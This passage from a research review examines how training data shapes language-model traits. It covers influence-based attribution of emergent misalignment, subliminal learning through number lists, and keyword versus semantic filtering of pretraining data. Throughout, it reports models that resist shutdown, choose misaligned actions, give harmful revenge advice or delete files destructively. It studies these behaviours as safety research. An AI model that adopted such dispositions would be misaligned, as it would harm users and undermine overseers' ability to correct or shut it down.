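A likely reason is that a wrong sum doesn't sound evil, so the model's activations on it don't point in the evil direction. Training on many wrong sums can still move the model in that direction, and only a method that uses gradients can detect this. A document's activations can therefore fail to match its effect on the model, much as relevance ratings failed to match tail-patch scores when Li, Le and colleagues compared them.

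The results on real data were closer. The researchers ranked human-written assistant conversations from the OpenAssistant collection and fine-tuned a base model on only the safest ones. Fine-tuning on all the data raised the model's evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 and its instruction-following score from 38 to 67. Fine-tuning on the 5 percent that the vector filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score with an evil score of 0.8. Concept influence did slightly worse than ordinary influence when very little data remained, though the difference was within the error bars.

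### The revenge example

One test question is how to get revenge on someone. The fine-tuned Qwen model recommends a weapon from the black market and mentions identity verification, privacy concerns and freedom of speech laws. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to group the training examples by feature, then added up the influence of each group.

Under ordinary influence, the top features included legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences. Under concept influence, they included slavery and historical oppression, conspiracy theories and crime, and almost all the examples they came from were misaligned. The researchers take the first list as a sign that ordinary scores follow incidental content in the reply. That is plausible for the legal terms, but the reply contains nothing about tax or food, so those features could be noise. The paper doesn't count shared words or compare its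 rankings with BM25's.

It also reports that the top feature under concept influence scored nearly 2,000 times higher than the top feature under ordinary influence. This ratio means little because concept influence measures a change in an activation, while ordinary influence measures a change in a log-probability.

Ordinary influence also identified harmful data. Removing its highest-scoring examples lowered the evil rating, though by less. A ranking can therefore be useful for changing a trait even when its list of features looks unrelated to that trait.

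The choice of direction also partly determines the result. A search with a direction for evil should find data about oppression and crime, just as a direction for food would presumably find recipes. The themes therefore don't show that the model used a general concept of evil to produce its reply. The retraining results are better evidence, because removing examples chosen with an irrelevant direction shouldn't reduce the trait much. Repeating the experiment with random directions, or with directions for other unpleasant traits, would show how much the results depend on this particular concept.

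### Traits that persist after removal

Emergent misalignment may be unusually easy to trace because the researchers deliberately added its cause. Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, studied more ordinary behaviours, such as using bold text, presenting both sides of a question, leaning liberal, or telling users that their feelings are valid. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on about 25,000 general assistant examples, removed the 10 or 25 percent that various methods ranked highest for each behaviour, and retrained. For most behaviours, with the clear exception of refusal, this worked no better than removing random examples.

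The result for feelings is hard to explain with the phrase account. Fewer than 0.2 percent of the examples contained "valid" together with a word like "feeling" or "concern", but removing the top 10 percent didn't make the model say "your feelings are valid" less often. Fine-tuning on coding problems alone also produced this behaviour, though less of it.

OLMo had already seen instruction-following examples earlier in training, so these results don't show that it learned a general trait from the fine-tuning data. Rosser and Lee suspect that fine-tuning mostly brought out assistant personas the model already had. When they started from an earlier version of the model, removal worked somewhat better, especially for validating feelings, so the relevant phrases could have been in data they never scored.

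They also checked their methods on emergent misalignment, using 6,000 examples of risky financial advice mixed with 6,000 harmless conversations. Each method removed half of the mixture:

| Method | Share of the risky advice removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0% | 18.7% |
| Random | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Shift in activations | 67.6% | 6.1% |
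| Linear classifier on activations | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Language model as judge | 97.3% | 0.0% |

EK-FAC did much worse here than in the other two studies. It removed more of the risky advice than the shift in activations did but left twice as much misalignment, so it must have missed some of the advice that mattered most. The harmless half was general conversations, which made the task easy for methods that recognise risky financial advice by its content. Paulo and colleagues' main experiments had no harmless half, so recognising harm was less useful there.

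Gradient scores can also succeed for reasons unrelated to the behaviour. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, used reinforcement learning to strengthen a small model's habit of answering the made-up word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT", then tried to find the responsible training responses. Ranking training steps by gradient size, without any query, did 4.2 to 4.5 times better than chance. This matched or beat the best targeted method in two of three training runs. The planted reward made the gradients larger in the steps where it applied. Trait studies should therefore include a ranking by gradient size as a baseline.

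### Rewriting influential responses

Deleting an example tests only what its original response taught the model. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* instead uses influence scores to choose examples, then keeps each instruction and replaces the response. The main trait studied was abstention, or declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. The researchers ranked fine-tuning examples for four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, selected the top or bottom 2.5 percent, and retrained with the data in the same order each time.

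Deleting these examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Replacing their responses with refusals to answer made the models abstain more, and replacing them with direct answers made them abstain less. Both effects were larger than those of rewriting random examples.

Refusal of harmful requests showed a similar pattern. The table gives OLMo2-7B's safety scores on HarmBench, where the unmodified model scored 0.841. The influential examples are those whose attribution scores predict that they promote refusal.

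| Change to the examples | Influential examples | Random examples |
|---|---|---|
| Doubled weight | 0.816 | 0.853 |
| Deleted | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Rewritten to refuse | 0.859 | 0.844 |
| Rewritten to comply | 0.416 | 0.631 |

Doubling the weight of examples that supposedly promote refusal lowered the score instead of raising it. Rewriting them to comply had by far the largest effect. The advantage over random examples nearly disappeared on a different set of harmful requests, where rewriting influential examples to comply lowered the score from 0.792 to 0.334 and rewriting random ones lowered it to 0.346. Rewriting examples to refuse also made the model refuse more harmless requests.

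Rewriting worked for examples from both ends of the abstention ranking, and both ends contained unusually many questions that seem unanswerable. In one example near the top, the user asks for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and the assistant declines. In one near the bottom, the user asks whether two pieces of music are similar "or not something you know", and the assistant answers anyway. A possible explanation is that the score multiplies activation similarity by error similarity. A document needs contexts like the query's to get a large positive or negative score, and its response determines the sign. Rewriting changes only the response. When the researchers recomputed the scores with abstaining responses, examples from the bottom of the ranking switched from negative to positive.

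This supports the view that influence scores can find examples related to a trait, even where they fail to predict the effect of removing them. It is weaker evidence on whether the relation is abstract, because the rewritten responses came from stock templates, and a model could learn to use those phrases after certain kinds of question. Random examples got the same templates, so the advantage must come from the selected instructions, but these might resemble the test questions in wording as well as in being unanswerable. Selecting the examples with the strongest activation along an unanswerability direction increased abstention much less. The researchers suggest that many of those examples already had abstaining responses, which left little to change.

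### Subliminal learning

A trait can also pass through training data that has no apparent connection with it. Cloud and colleagues (2025) discovered this effect, known as subliminal learning, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. A system prompt tells a teacher model that it loves cats, and the teacher then continues lists of random three-digit numbers. The researchers discard outputs that contain anything except numbers and separators, then fine-tune a student model on the rest without the system prompt. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes says cats.

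Cloud and colleagues found that the effect largely depends on the teacher and student having the same base model. A short calculation, similar to one in their paper, suggests why. Suppose both start from the same weights and the teacher gets its trait from a small change $\Delta$. Its outputs on a prompt then change by about $J\Delta$, where $J$ holds the rates at which the outputs change with the weights. Training the student to match those outputs under squared error moves its weights by $\eta J^{\top}J\Delta$, where $\eta$ is the step size. The overlap between the student's move and the teacher's is

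$$\Delta\cdot\big(\eta J^{\top}J\Delta\big)=\eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2\;\ge 0$$

So to first order the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the prompts are about. A student with different weights has a different $J$, and the result no longer holds. Even with the same weights, moving towards the teacher overall doesn't guarantee that the student picks up this trait. The calculation also applies less directly to the cat experiment, where the teacher got its trait from a prompt.

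Later explanations involve particular tokens. Nief and colleagues cite a hypothesis by Zur and colleagues that making "owl" more likely unavoidably makes some unrelated number tokens more likely too, so training on those numbers makes "owl" more likely. They also cite Schrodi and colleagues, who traced the effect to the few positions where the teacher and student would predict different digits. Excluding those positions from the training loss eliminated the effect.

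Nief and colleagues argue that the effect is a by-product of LoRA. In their experiments on open models, it was strongest when the added weights had an intermediate capacity, though the exact capacity varied by animal, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. But Cloud and colleagues got their strongest and most consistent results through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service works, so the explanation may not apply to those results.

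The effect also depended on the system prompt. The table shows how often a Qwen student named the wolf at the LoRA capacity that worked best for each fine-tuning prompt. Before fine-tuning, it named the wolf 8.9 percent of the time.

| System prompt in fine-tuning | Tested with the Qwen prompt | Tested with the ChatGPT prompt | Tested with no prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen…" | 50.4% | 19.9% | 12.9% |
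| "You are ChatGPT…" | 0.9% | 97.9% | 13.0% |

Switching on the added weights only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt recovered most of the effect for cats and eagles. With an empty system prompt, the effect depended on the formatting tokens that mark the turns of a chat, and disappeared when the model was fine-tuned without them.

Shared tokens therefore matter in subliminal learning, but they are unrelated to animals. Numbers from a teacher with no favourite animal would come with the same prompt and formatting, so this overlap can't explain why the student prefers wolves to cats. The numbers also don't resemble the answer "wolf" in meaning, theme, procedure or attitude. Their influence depends on how one model's weights happen to connect numbers and animals, so it is neither token overlap nor abstract influence as most studies understand it.

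This adds a third possibility besides shared words and shared themes. To establish abstract influence, a study therefore has to identify what the document and the query have in common, as well as rule out shared words. A document that looks irrelevant is also not always an estimation error. The source code that ranked highly for the babysitting problem was probably noise, but lists of numbers that had taught a model to like wolves would look just as irrelevant. A filter that checks training data for words or meaning would not catch those lists.

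Researchers could test whether influence functions detect training data that passes on a trait without visible signs of it in the text. They could mix number lists from a teacher model that prefers wolves with lists from a neutral one, fine-tune a student on the mixture, and score each list's influence on the answer "wolf". BM25 and embeddings should distinguish the two sources no better than chance. If gradient-based scores did better, and removing the top-ranked lists weakened the student's preference, those scores would have detected an influence that readers could not see in the text.

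## Keyword and semantic filtering of pretraining data

Developers filter pretraining data by deleting documents they don't want a model to learn from. A keyword filter selects these documents by their words, and a semantic filter selects them by their meaning. Most unwanted text can be recognised in one of these ways, but number lists that carry a hidden preference would get past any filter that examines content. Comparing how keyword and semantic filtering affect a trait could show what kind of document the trait depends on, without any influence scores.

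### How the filters select documents

A keyword blocklist filter removes every document that contains a listed word or phrase, or some minimum number of them. It needs little compute, and anyone can see why it removed a document. According to *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), the filters for C4, the web corpus in which Chang and colleagues traced facts, included a list of sexual vocabulary.

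A classifier learns from documents labelled by people or a language model. It then scores each new document, and the developer removes those that score above some threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more unwanted text but also removes more harmless text.

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tested several ways of finding text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One was fastText, which classifies a document by its words and pairs of adjacent words. It can learn that some words matter more than others, but it works more like a weighted blocklist than a classifier that responds to meaning.

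A language-model judge reads each document together with a written definition of what to remove. The definition can specify an attitude regardless of topic, which is hard to do with a list of words. But judges need a lot of compute, and Chen and colleagues found that scanning a whole pretraining corpus with Claude 3.5 Sonnet would take too much. Shared words also skew some judges' ratings, as with the relevance ratings described earlier.

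Developers can also combine filters. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter language model and a smaller embedding-based classifier each rate how harmful a document was, and used the higher of the two ratings. This catches more harmful text than one filter would, but a false alarm from either is enough to flag a document.

### An essay and a story

Suppose a developer wants to remove text that shows reluctance to be shut down, and the blocklist contains "AI", "robot", "shut down" and "off switch". Here are two made-up documents:

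- An essay on AI safety: "An AI should never resist when people shut down its servers. A robot that guards its off switch is a failure of engineering."
- A story: "When the clockmaker reached for the key, the brass bird hid it under her wing. 'One more song,' she begged. 'I am not ready for the dark.'"

The blocklist removes the essay, which argues against the trait but contains all four terms, and keeps the story, which shows the trait but contains none of the terms. A classifier trained mainly on stories about computers might also keep the story. A judge told to flag any character who tries to avoid being switched off should flag the story and not the essay.

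The judge could still remove a memoir by a patient who wants more time to live. Whether that is a mistake depends on which documents the model learns the trait from, which nobody knows in advance. The second-ranked document for the 52-billion-parameter model's shutdown reply was about a man dying of thirst, so the memoir might influence the model too.

The table gives invented counts for a corpus of 100,000 documents, of which 1,000 show the trait:

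| Documents | Total | Blocklist removes | Classifier removes | Judge removes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show the trait and contain a listed term | 300 | 300 | 270 | 290 |
| Show the trait without a listed term | 700 | 0 | 230 | 560 |
| Contain a listed term but don't show the trait | 4,000 | 4,000 | 400 | 200 |
| Neither | 95,000 | 0 | 100 | 950 |
| All | 100,000 | 4,300 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

Recall, the share of the trait documents that a filter removes, is 30 percent for the blocklist, 50 percent for the classifier and 85 percent for the judge. Precision, the share of removed documents that show the trait, is 7 percent for the blocklist, 50 percent for the classifier and 42.5 percent for the judge. When a trait is rare in the corpus, even an accurate judge removes a lot of harmless text. This judge wrongly removes only 1 percent of the 95,000 unrelated documents, but those 950 make up almost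 half of what it removes.

### What a comparison can show

The deletion predictions described earlier imply that a blocklist should be enough to weaken a trait that depends on shared vocabulary. If the trait depends on theme or attitude, the brass bird and similar stories would still sustain it, and only a semantic filter should work.

However, the blocklist and the judge in the example remove 490 of the same documents, 290 of which show the trait. If either filter weakened the trait, removing those 290 could be the reason. Because they have both the vocabulary and the attitude, the result might not show which one mattered. A more informative comparison is between the documents that only the blocklist flags and those that only the judge flags.

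The blocklist also deletes more than twice as many documents as the judge. Training on less text, or on repeated text that fills the gap, may by itself change how a model behaves.

False positives can reverse the result. If essays like the one above teach a model to accept shutdown, deleting thousands of them could strengthen its resistance to shutdown, and the blocklist would seem to have failed even if removing the other documents had helped. False positives do more damage when developers train a model against the flagged text instead of just deleting it. *DETER* (2026) applies this method to medical text but leaves open how sensitive the method is to a classifier's false positives.

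Fine-tuning can hide a difference between two pretrained models or bring back the vocabulary that a filter removed. Researchers therefore need to test the models before and after fine-tuning.

### Hazardous knowledge

The most detailed comparison of a blocklist with and without a classifier concerns knowledge rather than a trait. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens and tried to keep them from learning biology related to bioweapons. To build the blocklist, they had a language model extract technical terms from 15,231 papers on the subject and kept those that were much rarer in ordinary biology. The list had 6,178 terms, including "phlebovirus" and "viral assembly".

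The blocklist-only pipeline removed any document with two or more of these terms. This was 8.42 percent of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.36 percent in a shorter final stage with more scientific text. In the other pipeline, a classifier reviewed the documents the blocklist flagged and restored those it classified as harmless. This reduced the share removed in the final stage to 4.96 percent.

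The models then answered multiple-choice questions about the hazardous material, once with all four options shown and once with each answer scored separately. Random guessing gives 25 percent accuracy. General ability is measured as the average score on four other tests.

| Filter, main stage | Filter, final stage | Hazardous, options shown | Hazardous, options hidden | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
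| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist | 36.8% | 25.2% | 56.2% |

All four pipelines reduced hazardous knowledge by about the same amount. The small differences depend on the type of question and could be due to chance. So nearly half of the documents that the blocklist removed from the final stage seem to have contributed little to hazardous knowledge. Keeping them may have slightly improved general ability.

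The comparison doesn't cover documents that the blocklist missed, because the classifier never saw them. The classifier could only return flagged documents to the corpus, so a hazardous text without the listed terms stayed in under every pipeline. If the filter targeted a trait instead, a document that conveyed the trait without using any listed term would always get through.

O'Brien and colleagues report that the blocklist found 98 percent of the hazardous documents in a test set (recall), and that 58 percent of what it flagged was hazardous (precision). When they added web pages labelled by a language model, precision fell to 44 percent and recall stayed at 98 percent. But they took those pages from ones the blocklist had already flagged, so it couldn't have missed any. The recall figure therefore comes mainly from scientific papers and rewritten versions of them, and may be too high for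 the web as a whole.

Hazardous biology is also unusually well suited to a blocklist, since it is hard to explain how a virus works without naming its parts. Reluctance to be shut down is harder to filter this way because it has no technical vocabulary.

### Accuracy on labelled text and effect on the model

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic compared a wider range of filters, again for hazardous knowledge. They tested most of them on synthetic documents and measured their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. A prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.96, and a much smaller model fine-tuned on labelled examples scored 0.94. They did not compute F1 for their string-matching filter, which measures how densely a document mentions certain hazardous names, because they designed it to catch only some of the harmful text.

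They then pretrained models with three filters: the fine-tuned classifier alone, the classifier together with string matching, and the classifier followed by the prompted judge. Adding string matching made no consistent difference, perhaps because the classifier already caught most documents with those names. With the judge added, hazardous knowledge was slightly higher than with no filtering, although the judge had been the most accurate method on the labelled documents. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because real web pages differ too much from the synthetic test documents.

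Filtering with the classifier alone lowered accuracy on hazardous questions from 33.7 to 30.8 percent (guessing gives 25 percent), without a significant loss elsewhere. The filtered and unfiltered datasets contained the same number of documents because the researchers drew the filtered one from a larger pool. They didn't train a model on data filtered by string matching alone, so the experiment doesn't compare keyword filtering with semantic filtering.

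This result matters for studies of traits because a judge that recognises the attitude in test stories may still choose the wrong documents from a corpus. Chen and colleagues propose using influence functions instead of a classifier to choose which documents to remove.

### From knowledge to dispositions

O'Brien and colleagues doubt that filtering works as well for dispositions as it does for knowledge. They suggest that precise facts come from a small set of documents, whereas a tendency to be toxic or to comply with harmful requests requires no precise knowledge. Their evidence includes models from *Safety Pretraining* that were trained on data without harmful text. After safety fine-tuning, these models were sometimes easier to attack than models trained on unfiltered data, possibly because a model needs some understanding of harmful behaviour to avoid it.

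Maini and colleagues chose semantic ratings because they considered profanity checkers and lists of banned websites too crude to catch subtler harm. They also rewrote much of the harmful text instead of only deleting it. For example, a web page about a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. The full method also included examples of refusals and tags marking harmful passages. It reduced the success rate of attacks from 38.8 to 8.4 percent, but this result doesn't isolate the effect of the choice of filter.

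### Text about AI systems

Tice and colleagues filtered data to target a disposition directly, but they used only a blocklist. Besides the models described earlier, they trained one on a corpus with most discussion of AI removed.

Tice and colleagues used a blocklist to filter documents. Some terms, such as "HAL 9000", "OpenAI" and "transformer", were enough to remove a document on their own. Others counted only in combination, when a word like "robot" appeared in the same document as a word like "kills" or "dangerous". They adjusted the list until it caught all 230 documents in a labelled set that showed AI systems or other intelligent beings in conflict with humans, while flagging less than a tenth of the corpus. It flagged 9.30 percent of the main pretraining data, and they replaced the removed documents by repeating ones that had passed.

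They accepted many false positives in return. For example, the filter removed a podcast transcript that advertises a networking course and then speculates about war between humans and a similar species. It also removed neutral and favourable text about AI, including technical articles.

The table gives the share of misaligned choices for several models. The added documents resembled the "similar" scenarios but not the others. The last column gives results on similar scenarios after fine-tuning, without a system prompt.

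| Pretraining data | Similar scenarios | Other scenarios | Similar, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 39.6% | 34.9% |
| AI text removed | 30.9% | 21.7% | 30.8% |
| Bad AI added throughout | 50.8% | 40.1% | 26.9% |
| Bad AI added at the end | 73.5% | 67.9% | 45.7% |
| Good AI added throughout | 9.2% | 5.9% | 13.2% |
| AI text removed, good AI added throughout | 4.2% | 4.0% | 15.6% |

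Removing AI text made the model choose the misaligned action less often, even in scenarios unrelated to the synthetic documents. Lack of knowledge alone doesn't explain the drop, because a model guessing between two actions would choose the misaligned one half the time. A blocklist can therefore weaken a model's tendency to choose misaligned actions.

The blocklist targets a topic, and nearly all stories about dangerous machines contain one of its terms, so it removed vocabulary, topic and attitude together. The result therefore does not show that the disposition depended on vocabulary. The study also lacks a control model trained with a random 9.30 percent of the corpus removed, which would show how much of the change came from losing and repeating text. Comparing the blocklist with a judge that removed only hostile portrayals of AI would help separate the effect of attitude from that of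 topic.

The earlier finding that bad behaviour didn't carry over to new scenarios depends on when in training the model sees documents about badly behaved AI. When these documents made up half of a final 1 billion tokens, the share of misaligned choices in those scenarios rose from 39.6 to 67.9 percent.

For this disposition, however, adding text with a broadly similar attitude was apparently not enough. Tice and colleagues also tried adding fiction with admirable AI characters, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, but it worked much less well than documents about AI systems in dilemmas like those in the test. They suggest several reasons: those documents closely resemble the test, much of the fiction's text is plot and scenery, and a model of this size has difficulty applying lessons from everyday stories to high-stakes decisions.

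### What survived later training

All the models received the same fine-tuning, on about 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse replies. This fine-tuning reduced the benefit of filtering from 13.8 percentage points to 4.1, but the benefit was still 9.6 points when a system prompt called the model an AI assistant.

The benefit of adding good examples lasted longer than the benefit of filtering. Filtering the corpus as well gave a small extra improvement in the pretrained model, but none after fine-tuning without a system prompt.

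The model trained on documents about badly behaved AI throughout pretraining was also less aligned than the unfiltered model before fine-tuning, but more aligned afterwards. Tice and colleagues think that early exposure to a behaviour may make it easier to train away. Testing the models at only one stage could therefore give a misleading picture of whether such documents help or harm alignment.

The differences between models mostly persisted through further training on multiple-choice questions and Python code. However, all four main models became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on bad medical, financial or sports advice (an effect called emergent misalignment), and none was consistently better than the others. Tice and colleagues trained only one model for each dataset, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

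### Equal amounts removed

As of October 2026, no published study appears to compare how keyword and semantic filters affect a model's disposition when both remove the same amount of text.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) uses the right design but applies it to a different target, medical knowledge. The researchers set every classifier's threshold to flag exactly 20 percent of tokens, then trained a series of models on each filtered corpus. Differences between the models could therefore come from which tokens a classifier chose, but not from how many. The researchers removed single tokens instead of whole documents, which may suit medical terms better than attitudes, since an attitude usually takes at least a sentence to express.

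*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) is the closest study of a disposition. A teacher model that preferred destructive actions, such as deleting files, generated records of its work for training student models. The researchers filtered these records by keyword, then added a language-model judge. The judge correctly flagged five destructive test cases that contained none of the keywords, but it found only one of 1,200 records to remove. The students' rate of destructive behaviour was 35.5 percent without the judge and 41.8 percent with it.

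The rise is probably noise, since removing that one record changed one student's rate from 8.8 to 27.8 percent. The judge had almost nothing left to remove, so the study can't compare the two filters. It does show that a disposition can be transmitted through data that has passed both kinds of filter, and that a few training runs are too few to detect small effects.

A proper test for reluctance to be shut down could start with a blocklist drawn from the wording of replies that show it, rather than from general terms about AI. Researchers would then rank documents by the density of these terms. For the semantic filter, a judge would label a random sample of the whole corpus, and a classifier trained on those labels would score the rest. The sample must not come from the blocklist's results, because the classifier would then never be trained on stories with few or none of the listed terms,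 such as the one about the brass bird.

The researchers would then remove text that only the judge flags from one model's training data, and an equal amount that only the blocklist flags from another's. In the example above, the judge alone flags 1,510 documents, 560 of which show the trait. The blocklist alone flags 3,810, and a random 1,510 of those would include about four that show it. One control model would be trained with 1,510 random documents removed, and another with none removed. The removed documents should be similar in length and genre, and their replacements should come from the same pool of unflagged text.

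If the trait changed only when the blocklist's documents were removed, it would depend on vocabulary, even in texts that don't express the attitude. If it changed only when the judge's documents were removed, it would depend on theme or attitude. If neither removal changed it, the next step would be to remove the documents that both filters flag. The trait might also come from text that neither filter flags, or from so many documents that deleting some has no visible effect.

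The test questions should ask the models to choose between actions, and should describe those actions without any of the listed terms. The models should answer them before and after identical fine-tuning. Training one 6.9-billion-parameter model cost Tice and colleagues about $35,000, so four conditions with three runs each would cost around $420,000. Repeating the experiment with much smaller models would add little to the cost and would test whether dependence on vocabulary decreases as models grow.
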